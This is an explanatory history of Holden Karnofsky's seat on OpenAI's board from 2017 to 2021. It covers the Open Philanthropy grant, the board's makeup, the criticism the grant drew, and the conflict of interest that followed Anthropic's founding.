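# Holden Karnofsky's departure from OpenAI's board in 2021

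## The 2017 grant that brought a board seat

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker in San Francisco, recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory, and Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. He left in the second half of 2021. The stated reason was a conflict of interest, because his wife, Daniela Amodei, had co-founded Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI.

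OpenAI began in December 2015 as a charity. Its founders, including Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, announced $1 billion in pledged donations and a plan to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, without needing to earn a return. A charity of this kind has no shareholders. Its highest authority is its board of directors, who owe their loyalty to the charitable purpose and need not work there. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's attorney general, includes the bylaws that took effect in January 2016. They gave the board all the organisation's powers and capped it at seven directors, each with one vote. The directors could dismiss any officer, including the chief executive, with or without cause. From 2019 the board also controlled OpenAI's new for-profit arm, so Karnofsky's seat came to carry far more power than it had when he took it.

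Open Philanthropy advised wealthy donors, chiefly the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, on where their money would do the most good. It had close ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to help others, and it counted the risks of advanced AI among its main concerns. Karnofsky, who had earlier co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, was its Executive Director in 2017. He became co-chief executive only after the grant, though later accounts often call him chief executive at the time. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

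### The terms of the deal

Open Philanthropy (2017) described the grant as $10 million a year for three years in general support, which OpenAI could spend as it chose. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, published the same terms. The money arrived as three gifts of $10 million in 2017, 2018 and 2019, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk used to say he put $100M in OpenAI* (2023), an investigation based largely on tax filings.

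Karnofsky was to join the board and, together with one other director whom Open Philanthropy did not name, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. He planned to visit the office about once a week for all-staff and other meetings. That is a heavy commitment for an outside director; the bylaws required only one board meeting a year. His preliminary list of things to argue for had three items:

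- research on alignment (making AI systems do what their designers intend), so far as there was promising work to do
- intensive analysis of the policy problems that future AI might raise
- high-quality basic research

Open Philanthropy also hoped to bring OpenAI closer to groups that worked mainly on AI risk, such as the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that Open Philanthropy funded too.

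Open Philanthropy planned an informal review each year and a deeper one at the end of the three years, when it would consider renewing the grant. It wrote down three questions in advance: whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did or changed Open Philanthropy's own thinking, whether OpenAI was still one of the few leading AI laboratories, and how closely OpenAI's leaders agreed with Open Philanthropy about the main risks. The first question was easy to answer yes to, since a change in Open Philanthropy's thinking would have been enough even if OpenAI had done nothing differently. The standard for renewal was higher. OpenAI had to look like a significant force for reducing risk, or Karnofsky's involvement had to be tangibly helping it become one.

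Open Philanthropy wrote that general support for OpenAI would probably do some good, but that the argument for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". Some laboratories outside universities and government were trying to build transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy thought the leading laboratories, with the best researchers, would largely determine whether safety research had a good place to be done, whether other scientists took it seriously, and how policy discussions went once such systems seemed near. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best, and it wanted to be close to at least one of them. It also expected to learn about the field and get to know its leading researchers.

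OpenAI also appealed to Open Philanthropy because the two agreed on some things and differed on others. Open Philanthropy regarded OpenAI's leaders as sharing its values, but it had disagreed with how OpenAI described the risks at its launch, when the founders stressed spreading AI as widely as possible. Open Philanthropy thought this approach might prove right, but that keeping some breakthroughs secure might equally prove necessary. By March 2017 it knew of no clear remaining disagreement, though it expected new ones. A board seat makes sense on that view, because a director can argue a point before the organisation has settled it.

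OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy responded with a different, larger proposal, which became the grant. It then visited the office, talked to OpenAI's leaders and consulted other AI laboratories, safety organisations and its own technical advisors. Writing on an effective altruism forum in March 2023, Moskovitz recalled that Altman was relaxed and would love to have them join, with "no worries if not". Moskovitz was a donor recalling events from more than six years earlier, but his account fits the write-up on the main point, since neither describes OpenAI as having to give up a board seat to get the money.

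### Who held the seat

In its 2017 write-up of the grant, Open Philanthropy named Karnofsky as the person who would join OpenAI's board. It specified a three-year term for the funding, but no term for the seat, no right to fill it again if Karnofsky left, and no link between the seat and further payments. People who discuss the grant often say that Open Philanthropy bought a board seat, and some later commentators have treated the seat as a lasting asset that it should have fought to keep, but the 2017 documents support a weaker claim.

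Under OpenAI's bylaws, only the sitting directors could elect or remove a director, elections took place every year, and no director could transfer a seat, whether for payment or otherwise. OpenAI also kept "complete control and discretion" over contributions unless its board resolved otherwise in a particular case. Open Philanthropy therefore could not own a seat in the way that an investor in a company can hold a contractual right to appoint a director. It could have had an understanding that the other directors would vote for its candidate, but nobody has published such an agreement. Karnofsky was in a stronger position than his employer because, as long as he was a director, he could vote on who else would sit on the board, including any successor.

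A gift also doesn't normally give the donor any later power over a charity. Sam Brunson, who teaches nonprofit law at Loyola University Chicago, told Fortune (2026) that a donor who dislikes how a charity later spends its money can generally only stop giving, unless the charity obtained the gift by fraud. He was discussing Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, but the rule applies to Open Philanthropy too. After Good Ventures paid the last instalment in 2019, Open Philanthropy's only remaining leverage was the prospect of more money and whatever influence Karnofsky had built up in person.

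Karnofsky described the arrangement differently in January 2023. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, an interview show, he said the grant had secured, among other things, "a board seat for Open Philanthropy for a few years", and explained that the aim was to help govern OpenAI during a formative stage. Taken literally, this means the seat belonged to Open Philanthropy and was temporary from the start, but the remark is weak evidence for either point. He was speaking from memory (he placed the grant in 2016), and he had been off the board for more than a year, so "a few years" may describe how long the seat lasted rather than what the two sides had agreed. The seat outlasted the grant's three-year term, since he was still a director in 2021. His remark does count against the idea that Open Philanthropy had paid for a permanent seat, because he did not describe it as one.

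It is unclear when Karnofsky took up the board seat. OpenAI's registration form, stamped 28 August 2017, has a space for all directors and officers. It lists Musk, Altman, Christopher Clark and Jonathan Levy but not Karnofsky, although Open Philanthropy had announced five months earlier that he would join. OpenAI may have filled in the form from an old list, or his election may have come later than the announcement suggests.

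### The ties that Open Philanthropy disclosed

The write-up's last two sentences disclose that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisors to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Dario's sister, Daniela. Open Philanthropy did not describe her as an OpenAI employee, though she later became one.

A conflict of interest is a personal, family or financial tie that could sway a director's decisions, or could seem to. Such conflicts are common on the boards of small organisations in a small field, and having one is not misconduct. Directors usually disclose the tie and recuse themselves from any discussion or vote it bears on, while continuing with the rest of their work. Under OpenAI's bylaws, a contract could stand even if a director had a financial interest in the other party or served as its director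 or officer. Either the board had to know the facts and a majority of the disinterested directors had to approve the contract in good faith, or the terms had to be fair to OpenAI. For other conflicts, the bylaws referred directors to whatever policy OpenAI had. When Christiano joined the same board in 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, announced that he would recuse himself in connection with his post as a senior technical advisor.

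In 2017 Karnofsky had personal ties to people who worked at OpenAI, which he was helping to govern. He might have favoured them by going easy on the work of his future brother-in-law, Dario Amodei, or by taking his housemates' side in an internal argument. The risk was greater because his brief was safety, which was Christiano's field. But only a few decisions, such as Amodei's pay or promotion, raised this problem, and they were easy to recognise, so Karnofsky could stay out of them. On most other matters, his household and OpenAI shared an interest in OpenAI doing well.

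The ties raise a harder question about the grant than about the board seat. Open Philanthropy wrote that it had relied largely on its technical advisors' views in judging OpenAI and DeepMind to be the leading laboratories, and it consulted those advisors again before settling the grant. At least two of them worked for OpenAI. Open Philanthropy did not say whether the two men stood aside. It also counted the "informal relationships" between the two staffs in the deal's favour, since they would make communication easier. Open Philanthropy deserves credit for disclosing all this in 2017, but the disclosure does not show how much the advice of friends and family influenced its decision.

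This would change if the Amodeis left for a competitor. A rival laboratory has a stake in nearly everything an AI company's board discusses, including how much money to raise, what to build next, when to release it, and whom to hire. A director married to one of the rival's founders would have to recuse themselves from most of the agenda, and would know OpenAI's confidential plans while sharing a home, and probably finances, with someone who could profit from them. Recusal works for occasional conflicts, but a director whose conflict covers the board's main business can in practice only resign or keep a seat they can hardly use.

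In February 2018, within a year of the grant, OpenAI announced that Musk would leave its board to remove a potential conflict as Tesla, his car company, turned more towards AI. That may not have been the only reason, since TechCrunch cites a report that he walked out after the other founders refused to let him run the organisation. But the public explanation set a precedent for a director leaving over a competing interest in AI. Karnofsky came to have a similar conflict when Anthropic was founded. His wife is its president, a position that 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that Open Philanthropy funds, has described as giving him conflicts of interest. He now works at Anthropic himself, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*.

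### Hoffman's criticism

The best-argued early objection to the deal came in April 2017 from the blogger Benjamin Ross Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, and had little to do with family. Some people had called the seat a bargain because $30 million was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had announced. Hoffman argued that if the sum meant little to OpenAI, it must have given up the seat for something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's endorsement of OpenAI as a safety project. By his count, the grant was also larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, which he took as a slight to the other groups.

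Readers pushed back in the comments. One asked what evidence there was that OpenAI needed anyone's approval, given its famous founders and its success in hiring. The same reader suggested that OpenAI might have given Karnofsky a seat without a donation, and that the donation gave it a convenient way to refuse other organisations that might ask for one. Hoffman thought much of this was probably true and saw no conflict with his own account. He argued that if OpenAI had only wanted Karnofsky's advice, it could have invited him to talk. He also expected that, a year later, someone who had not yet formed a view and was deciding where to put resources for AI safety would see OpenAI among Open Philanthropy's safety grants and read that as a recommendation.

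Open Philanthropy had explained the size of the grant a month earlier, warning that it could not easily convey all of its thinking. It considered AI risk an outstanding cause and was willing to spend heavily on a small chance of a very large effect. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within about 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. It also considered predictions beyond ten years so unreliable that a close relationship with a leading laboratory seemed more valuable than any single line of research. OpenAI had other substantial income, so the grant would not make it too dependent on one donor.

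These are good reasons to want to be near OpenAI, but they do less to explain why that should cost $30 million, and they don't address the question of endorsement. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) explains its October 2017 grant of $3.75 million to MIRI, a Berkeley research group that had worked on AI risk for much longer than OpenAI had existed. It says that Open Philanthropy had limited an earlier grant to MIRI to $500,000 partly because a larger one might "signal a stronger endorsement" than it intended. Open Philanthropy could hardly assume, then, that giving OpenAI 60 times as much as that earlier grant would signal no endorsement.

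Part of the gap between the OpenAI and MIRI grants reflects the size of the two organisations. The October grant to MIRI also ran for three years, so MIRI received $1.25 million a year, one eighth of OpenAI's $10 million. Open Philanthropy was aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget, which implies a budget of roughly $2.5 million a year. A grant the size of OpenAI's would have been four times that. The rest of the gap reflects Open Philanthropy's judgement of MIRI's research, of which it said it remained sceptical even as it increased the funding.

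The starting figure of $1 billion is a weaker point in Hoffman's argument. It was a pledge, as another of his readers observed at the time, and most of it never came. TechCrunch found that the nonprofit received $133.2 million in donations from its founding through 2021. OpenAI gave a matching account in March 2024, reporting less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. On those figures, Open Philanthropy's share was about 23%. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, less than one year's instalment of the grant. According to The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017*, Altman testified in 2026 that the organisation was running "on a shoestring" after Musk stopped paying, and that in 2018 it raised just under $50 million against a goal of $100 million. Good Ventures gave a fifth of the amount raised that year.

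So the money did matter to OpenAI, though it may have gained other things from the deal too, and the grant's size is not evidence that Open Philanthropy also gave something undisclosed. Hoffman had anticipated that the grant might be large relative to OpenAI's real funding. In that case, he wrote, his objection was that Open Philanthropy had substantially expanded an organisation whose work he believed made AI more dangerous.

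## Karnofsky's years on the board, 2017 to 2020

Karnofsky was on OpenAI's board by the end of 2017. OpenAI didn't list him on the registration form it filed that August, but named him as a director in that year's Form 990, the annual tax return of a US nonprofit. The form lists everyone who served as a director at any time in the year, so it can't show who was on the board on a given day. ProPublica's *Openai Inc* page, which collects these returns, has no record of OpenAI paying him for the role.

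### A changing board

Within months of the grant, OpenAI's founders were arguing over who would control the organization. In the summer of 2017, Musk, Brockman and Sutskever agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company to pay for computing power, according to a timeline that OpenAI (2024) published while Musk was suing it. Musk wanted most of the shares, full control and to be chief executive, and the others refused. He left the board in February 2018. The emails OpenAI has released from that summer name Musk, Brockman, Sutskever, Altman and Shivon Zilis, a venture capitalist who acted as a go-between for Musk. OpenAI blacked out some other recipients, so the emails don't show whether Karnofsky took part in the talks.

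Musk's exit left four directors: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and Karnofsky. For a short time Karnofsky therefore held a quarter of the votes, and he was the only director who had not co-founded OpenAI. OpenAI promised to add another director soon and to expand the board over time. The newcomers were:

- Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and an OpenAI donor (not the blogger who had criticised the grant)
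- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora
- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur
- Sue Yoon, who later led robotics projects at Google
- Zilis

In *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, Loeber used tax returns, archived web pages and LinkedIn profiles to work out when the directors joined. OpenAI (2019) also published a list of its directors on 11 March 2019, but the sources do not all agree.

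| Director | Form 990s naming them, 2017–2020 | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, Brockman, Sutskever | 2017–2020 | Co-founders |
| Karnofsky | 2017–2020 | Seat announced March 2017 |
| Musk | 2017, 2018 | Resigned 21 February 2018 |
| Chris Clark | 2017 | Off the board by 20 February 2018 |
| D'Angelo | 2018–2020 | Joined 24 April 2018 |
| McCauley | 2018–2020 | No known joining date |
| Yoon | 2018, 2019 | LinkedIn dates: September 2018 to November 2019 |
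| Reid Hoffman | 2019, 2020 | LinkedIn date: joined March 2018 |
| Zilis | 2020 | On the list of 11 March 2019 |

The sources conflict most clearly over Zilis and Yoon. OpenAI's March 2019 list includes Zilis but not Yoon. Loeber noticed that the homepage OpenAI launched the same day named Yoon but not Zilis, and the 2019 tax return did the same. Fortune (2026), covering Zilis's testimony in Musk's lawsuit, dates her service from 2020 to 2023, which makes it more likely that the list was wrong or premature. The tax returns may also contain mistakes. If Reid Hoffman joined in March 2018, OpenAI should have named him in its return for that year, but it did not.

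Whichever dates are right, Karnofsky's share of the votes fell from a quarter to an eighth. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020 lists eight voting directors. The 2016 bylaws had allowed only seven, so OpenAI had presumably raised the limit. The return lists four of the eight as independent under the tax rules, a status based mainly on pay and business dealings. Since three directors worked at OpenAI, one of the five outsiders did not qualify, but the return does not name that person. It may have been Zilis, whom OpenAI paid $200,000 that year, or Reid Hoffman, whose charitable foundation had invested in OpenAI's for-profit arm.

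### The for-profit arm

The nonprofit board's job grew in March 2019, when OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a company the board would also control. OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, more than it thought a nonprofit could raise. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a cap, set for the first investors at 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would own anything above it. Most of the staff moved to the company, which had about 100 employees.

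Only a minority of the board could hold a financial stake in OpenAI LP at any one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including payouts to investors and employees. OpenAI did not say who held stakes. If Karnofsky had none, he was one of the few people who could vote on those payouts. But employees could hold stakes, and his wife, Daniela Amodei, worked at OpenAI for part of his time on the board. OpenAI's public summary of the rules does not mention directors' partners.

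### After the funding ended

Good Ventures paid its last $10 million in 2019, and the three-year term ended in 2020. Karnofsky stayed on the board, and OpenAI's returns list him as a director for 2020 and 2021. If OpenAI still held the yearly elections its 2016 bylaws required, the other directors re-elected him after his employer stopped paying. A reader of Loeber's timeline wrote that the deal for the seat covered only three years, but Karnofsky's longer stay suggests any such limit was not strict.

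Open Philanthropy had planned an in-depth review at this point to decide whether to renew the grant. Its page about the grant still had no such review in April 2024. Good Ventures cannot have renewed the grant on the old scale, because OpenAI's nonprofit received only $2.7 million from all donors in 2020 and about $3,000 in 2021. OpenAI LP could raise money from investors by then, so Open Philanthropy may have seen no need to renew the grant. But it had also planned to assess whether the partnership had worked, and without a published assessment, outsiders have only scattered remarks to judge by.

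### What Karnofsky did with the seat

Moskovitz, whose money paid for the grant, gave the most direct account. He wrote in a forum discussion in March 2023 that Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and had encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them. Moskovitz was unsure how much he could legally share, and added that it is hard to establish what any one director has changed. In the same discussion, an anonymous commenter recalled an Open Philanthropy employee saying that the board seat had led to good changes that the employee could not describe because of a confidentiality agreement.

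This is weak evidence. Moskovitz described what Karnofsky tried to do, and a director can raise safety at every meeting without changing a decision. Moskovitz was not on the board, and he wrote after discussing the matter with Karnofsky. The commenter was repeating someone else's account from memory. Both accounts originated with people at or close to Open Philanthropy, who had reason to think well of the grant. Board discussions are normally confidential, which would make it hard for outsiders to tell whether Karnofsky had succeeded.

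Critics cite one small piece of contrary evidence, a reply Karnofsky gave in 2022 when agreements that stop former OpenAI staff from criticising the company came up. He said that he did not know whether OpenAI used them and that he had not signed one. A director responsible for governance might have been expected to find out. But he may have been choosing his words carefully, since he still had duties of confidentiality.

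Only one of the three questions that Open Philanthropy wrote down in 2017 has a clear public answer. OpenAI was still a leading laboratory in 2020, when it introduced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), up from 1.5 billion in its predecessor.

There is only circumstantial evidence that the partnership made a concrete difference to OpenAI. Karnofsky had said he would argue for alignment research and policy analysis, and by March 2019 safety and policy were two of OpenAI's three main areas of work. In its charter, OpenAI also said it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, to avoid a race that left too little time for safety. Open Philanthropy wanted results like these. But Dario Amodei and Christiano were at OpenAI before Karnofsky joined the board, and they or others could have brought about the same changes.

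Open Philanthropy has not said in detail how closely it agreed with OpenAI's leaders about the main risks. There is also no public evidence that the grant met the higher standard set for renewal, though Karnofsky may have met it in ways that remain confidential.

### Whether the grant sped up OpenAI

Critics on effective altruism forums have worried less about the board seat than that the grant may have helped OpenAI build powerful AI sooner, leaving less time to make it safe. They argue that the money let OpenAI operate longer before running out of cash, and that Open Philanthropy's support gave it credibility.

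One commenter explained the argument about money by comparing AI research to drawing balls from an urn, where, as an illustration, each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough. On those figures, the grant's $30 million buys thirty draws, which give a 26% chance of at least one breakthrough. Added to the roughly $103 million that OpenAI's nonprofit received from everyone else through 2020, the grant raises the chance from 64% to 74%. Added to $1 billion, it makes almost no difference. The grant's effect on the speed of AI research therefore depends on how much other money OpenAI could have found.

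Moskovitz thought OpenAI could have raised enough money without the grant. He put the chance that it would never have started at effectively zero. He was plainly right, since OpenAI had been running for more than a year when Open Philanthropy recommended the grant. But as another commenter pointed out to him, most critics were imagining an OpenAI with less money or worse terms, rather than no OpenAI at all. Moskovitz replied that OpenAI would have needed to raise only $30 million elsewhere, at any valuation. He had sat on the board of Vicarious, another AI laboratory, where investors had invested on the basis of a promising story and modest milestones. His best guess was that OpenAI would have raised money and created its for-profit arm sooner, though its first donors might instead have given more. He hoped the grant had slowed OpenAI down.

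Without Good Ventures' $30 million, OpenAI would have had a large gap to fill. OpenAI (2024) put gifts from everyone except Musk at over $90 million, and OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) puts Musk's donations at $38 million. Assuming that the $90 million figure includes Good Ventures, its $30 million was up to a third of the non-Musk gifts and a little under a quarter of all donations. Good Ventures gave nearly four-fifths as much as Musk.

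By the end of 2018, OpenAI had received $20 million of the grant, and its net assets were $2.2 million. Without the grant, and with nothing else changed, it would have owed almost $18 million more than it owned. At its 2018 rate of spending, $20 million covered four to five months. The last instalment probably did less to keep research going, because most of the staff moved to OpenAI LP in 2019 and the nonprofit spent only $3.3 million that year.

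None of this shows what OpenAI would have done without the grant. It could have found another donor, bought fewer computers or turned to investors sooner, and there is some evidence on each possibility.

In a similar emergency in late 2017, when Musk withheld funding, another donor, Reid Hoffman, covered salaries and operations. This supports Moskovitz's argument, but Hoffman was already a donor, and one rescue does not show that OpenAI could have found another $30 million. Moskovitz also suggested that OpenAI could in theory have drawn on the $1 billion its founders had announced. This is his weakest point, since most of that money never arrived.

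Buying fewer computers would have hurt OpenAI. In a July 2017 email, Sutskever wanted to go from 600 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models, to 5,000 as soon as possible. He estimated that they would cost no more than $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year. One instalment of the grant would have covered more than half of the combined cost. He also estimated that the hardware needed to build human-level AI would cost under $10 billion, a sum that made the entire grant look tiny.

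Brockman was proposing a for-profit company from 2018, while OpenAI was still receiving the grant. This supports Moskovitz's view that the for-profit arm was coming anyway, but it gives little reason to think the grant delayed it. The quarrel with Musk over control explains the wait until 2019 at least as well. Starting the company earlier would not necessarily have sped up progress, since it could have either given OpenAI large sums sooner or forced it to seek investors with less to show them.

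The credibility that Open Philanthropy's support gave OpenAI may have mattered more than the money, though it is harder to measure. Critics say the support encouraged people worried about AI risk to work at OpenAI, where some of them made its systems more capable. One forum participant guessed that these people had sped up the arrival of powerful AI by six months to three years, and that the money had done very little by comparison. The same person thought the grant was quite likely Open Philanthropy's best, because of the influence it bought, and did not think it was why most of those people had joined. Nobody can say how much the grant contributed without knowing who would have gone to OpenAI anyway.

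Karnofsky defended the grant on the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023. He accepted that faster AI progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had done good things and set important precedents, and was probably much more interested in the risks of advanced AI than the company that would have existed in its place. He also distinguished the grant from OpenAI's overall record, because much of the grant's purpose was to take part in early decisions rather than to boost the laboratory. The published transcript is garbled where he gives his verdict, but he seems to have counted the grant among Open Philanthropy's better ones.

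If Moskovitz is right that OpenAI would have existed anyway, Open Philanthropy deserves neither credit nor blame for its existence, and Karnofsky's comparison with a replacement company does little to defend the grant. Karnofsky's point about early decisions is a stronger defence, but it depends on what he achieved as a director, and he gave no examples.

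## Anthropic's founding and the departure in 2021

Karnofsky already had family ties to OpenAI when he joined its board. They became ties to a competitor over the next four years:

- **August 2017:** Karnofsky marries Daniela Amodei, five months after Open Philanthropy disclosed their engagement.
- **December 2020:** OpenAI announces the exit that takes Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues out of the company.
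- **2021:** The Amodeis found Anthropic and announce it publicly.
- **3 May 2021:** Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, joins OpenAI's board.
- **8 September 2021:** OpenAI announces that Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, has joined the board.
- **October or November 2021:** OpenAI takes Karnofsky's name off the list of directors on its website and adds Toner's.

Accounts differ on when Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*, put the departures in late 2020, while people on forums have dated them to May or June 2021. The later dates probably reflect when outsiders first heard of Anthropic. If the earlier date is right, Karnofsky stayed on OpenAI's board for at least four months after his wife left to start a rival.

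### When he left

Nobody has published the date of Karnofsky's resignation. When OpenAI (2021) announced Toner's appointment, it quoted Brockman and Altman on her knowledge of long-term risks and safety and noted that she used to work at Open Philanthropy. It did not mention Karnofsky, a vacancy or anyone she was replacing. The announcement shows that Toner had a seat by 8 September, but not whether Karnofsky still had his.

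That autumn, a reader of an effective altruism forum asked whether Karnofsky was still on OpenAI's board. Another quoted OpenAI's website, which named him among nine directors. A third pointed out that the list had to be out of date, because Toner wasn't on it. Later a reader reported that the site now named Toner and not Karnofsky. Loeber places the change between October and November 2021.

The website had therefore been wrong about Toner for at least three weeks, and could have been wrong about Karnofsky for as long or longer. The edit shows that he had gone by the end of November. The older list included Hurd, so someone at OpenAI must have updated it after 3 May. They left Karnofsky's name in place, which suggests that he was still a director then.

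OpenAI's Form 990 for 2021 lists both Karnofsky and Toner, which proves only that each was a director at some point that year. As Loeber notes, they may not have served at the same time.

The evidence is consistent with Karnofsky leaving at any time from early May to the end of November. Autumn is the most natural guess because Toner joined and the website was edited then, but the evidence would be the same if he had resigned in June. The website listed nine directors both before and after the edit, as expected if Toner replaced Karnofsky. She could still have joined a few weeks before he left, or some time after. Board minutes would show when he left, but OpenAI has not released them.

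### Where the stated reason comes from

Neither Karnofsky nor OpenAI appears to have publicly explained the departure at the time. Loeber looked for a press release and found none. By contrast, OpenAI had announced Musk's exit in 2018 and given a reason.

Later summaries of Karnofsky's career cite a short history of the board that TechCrunch published on 21 November 2023, four days after the board dismissed Altman. Loeber had given the same explanation three days earlier, writing that Karnofsky resigned "citing a potential conflict" because his wife was helping to start Anthropic. That wording implies that Karnofsky gave this reason himself, but Loeber named no statement or document.

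This explanation probably appeared earlier, in a comment on another forum. Its writer had looked into a more dramatic theory about Karnofsky and OpenAI and rejected it. The writer believed that Karnofsky had recently said, in an informal discussion, that he had to give up the seat because his fiancée's move to Anthropic created a conflict of interest. A second person replied that this matched their own understanding. The comment refers to Karnofsky as Open Philanthropy's chief executive, a job he gave up in 2023, so it probably predates both of the November 2023 articles.

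This is a weak source for a fact that people now repeat without qualification. The commenter was unsure of the remark, and described Daniela Amodei as Karnofsky's fiancée when the couple had been married for years. Karnofsky also had a chance to confirm the story in January 2023, when Patel asked him about the OpenAI grant in *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, but he talked about the board seat without saying why he had given it up.

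The explanation is still very likely true. It rests on a marriage and a company that are both matters of public record, and the timing fits. The main rival explanation, that the seat expired with the three-year grant, doesn't fit how long he stayed. The sources don't show whether the conflict was his only reason for leaving, or whether he offered to leave or the other directors asked him to.

### What the conflict involved

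Open Philanthropy had wanted a seat on OpenAI's board partly for what Karnofsky would learn there. His access to OpenAI's internal information created a conflict of interest once his wife was running Anthropic, a competitor.

A director of an AI company can expect to hear which research projects are going well, which have failed, how much computing power the next model will need and roughly when it will be ready. Knowing about the failures is especially valuable to a rival, which can avoid spending months and millions of dollars repeating them. Anthropic's founders had worked on OpenAI's models until a few months earlier, so they would have understood the significance of even a passing remark.

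The two companies were also recruiting from the same small group. Karen Hao's *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of her book on OpenAI, describes how people worried about catastrophic risks from AI joined Anthropic in these years and also refilled OpenAI's safety teams. An OpenAI director might learn what the company paid its researchers, which of them were unhappy, and what it would offer to keep them. Anthropic could have used any of this to hire them away.

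Fundraising posed the same difficulty, since both companies needed large sums for computing power and could approach the same investors. Someone who knew the price and terms OpenAI offered investors, and the doubts those investors had expressed, would know how to pitch against it.

Nobody has produced evidence that Karnofsky leaked anything, and these concerns don't depend on his having done so. The other directors would have had to trust him to keep a growing number of secrets from his wife. If they had started to speak less freely around him, the board would have worked less well even if he kept every confidence.

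Recusal would have dealt with only part of this. A director who leaves the room for a vote may already have read the papers for it, and even an agenda can reveal that a company is raising money or planning a launch. Neither recusal nor resignation erases what a director already knows, but a director who resigns stops receiving new information, and plans in this industry go out of date quickly.

Karnofsky was on the board to oversee safety and governance, which made his conflict of interest worse because disagreement about safety was a large part of why the Amodeis had left. If an employee had complained to the board that OpenAI was neglecting safety, Karnofsky would have been judging a milder version of his wife's criticism of the company. OpenAI had also promised in its charter to help a safety-minded rival, and Anthropic was an obvious candidate. Karnofsky could not credibly have voted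 on whether OpenAI owed it that help.

Karnofsky's conflict was greatest in the board's most important votes, such as whether to dismiss the chief executive, because Anthropic had the most at stake in them. Keeping a safety-minded director with a conflict might still have been better than losing him if he could have kept his vote on those questions.

### The quarrel with Altman

The Amodeis left after a long dispute with Altman, and Karnofsky was on the board throughout. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz gave a detailed account in a 2026 New Yorker article, which Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed and quoted at length in *OpenAI #16*.

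According to that account, Dario Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands while OpenAI was negotiating its 2019 deal with Microsoft. The top demand was to keep the charter's promise to merge with or assist another project. Altman agreed. In June, as the deal was about to close, Amodei found that it now let Microsoft block any merger. He confronted Altman, who denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman told the magazine that he doesn't remember this.

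According to Amodei's notes, Altman called in both siblings some months later and told them he had it "on good authority" from a senior executive that they were plotting a coup. Daniela Amodei fetched the executive, who denied saying so. Altman then denied having made the claim, according to a person briefed on the exchange. Altman says he accused them only of "political behavior". Much of this account comes from the notes of someone who went on to found a competitor, but the magazine asked Altman about it, and he disputed parts and said he could not recall others.

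Hao describes similar motives. In her account, Amodei thought Altman's lack of openness about the Microsoft deal and his habit of telling people what they wanted to hear were dangerous in someone who might control very powerful AI. Mathews and Goldman also mention a worry that commercial products were crowding out safety research.

In November 2023, The New York Times reported that the scientist who left to form Anthropic, along with other researchers, had first gone to the board to try to push Altman out, and that they left after they failed. The newspaper attributed this account, which Willison quoted in *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, to three people familiar with the attempt. It dated the episode to 2021, which is hard to reconcile with departures in late 2020, so the appeal probably took place in 2020.

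Karnofsky was a director in either year. If the report is right, his brother-in-law asked the board to remove Altman as chief executive, and his wife was among those who then left. The board had eight voting members in 2020, including Altman and his close ally Brockman. If both had voted against removal, a majority of five would have required all but one of the other directors. If Karnofsky had recused himself because of his family, as one might expect, the researchers could have lost a likely supporter.

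Karnofsky's part in this is not publicly known. The reports do not say whether the researchers approached him, whether he backed them, or whether the board voted. His marriage is not reliable evidence of his views, since he later complained that people inferred his opinions from it and said they had been wrong more than once.

An earlier disagreement is better documented. While OpenAI was setting up OpenAI LP, its for-profit arm, Karnofsky objected that the plan severely undervalued the nonprofit. "I can't do that in good faith," he said, according to the New Yorker. According to notes from the time, he voted against it. A lawyer for the board warned that his dissent might prompt an investigation of the new structure, and the minutes then recorded his vote as an abstention, apparently without his consent. OpenAI disputes this. It told the magazine that several employees remember Karnofsky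 abstaining. It also produced the minutes, but they can't settle the matter because they are the record alleged to be false.

Although the details are disputed, in both accounts Karnofsky declined to support one of the most important decisions the board made while he was on it, and the plan went ahead anyway. Previously, the best evidence of what he did with his seat was vague recollections. His objection also went against his family's likely financial interests, since a low price for the nonprofit's share would have left more for employees such as his wife.

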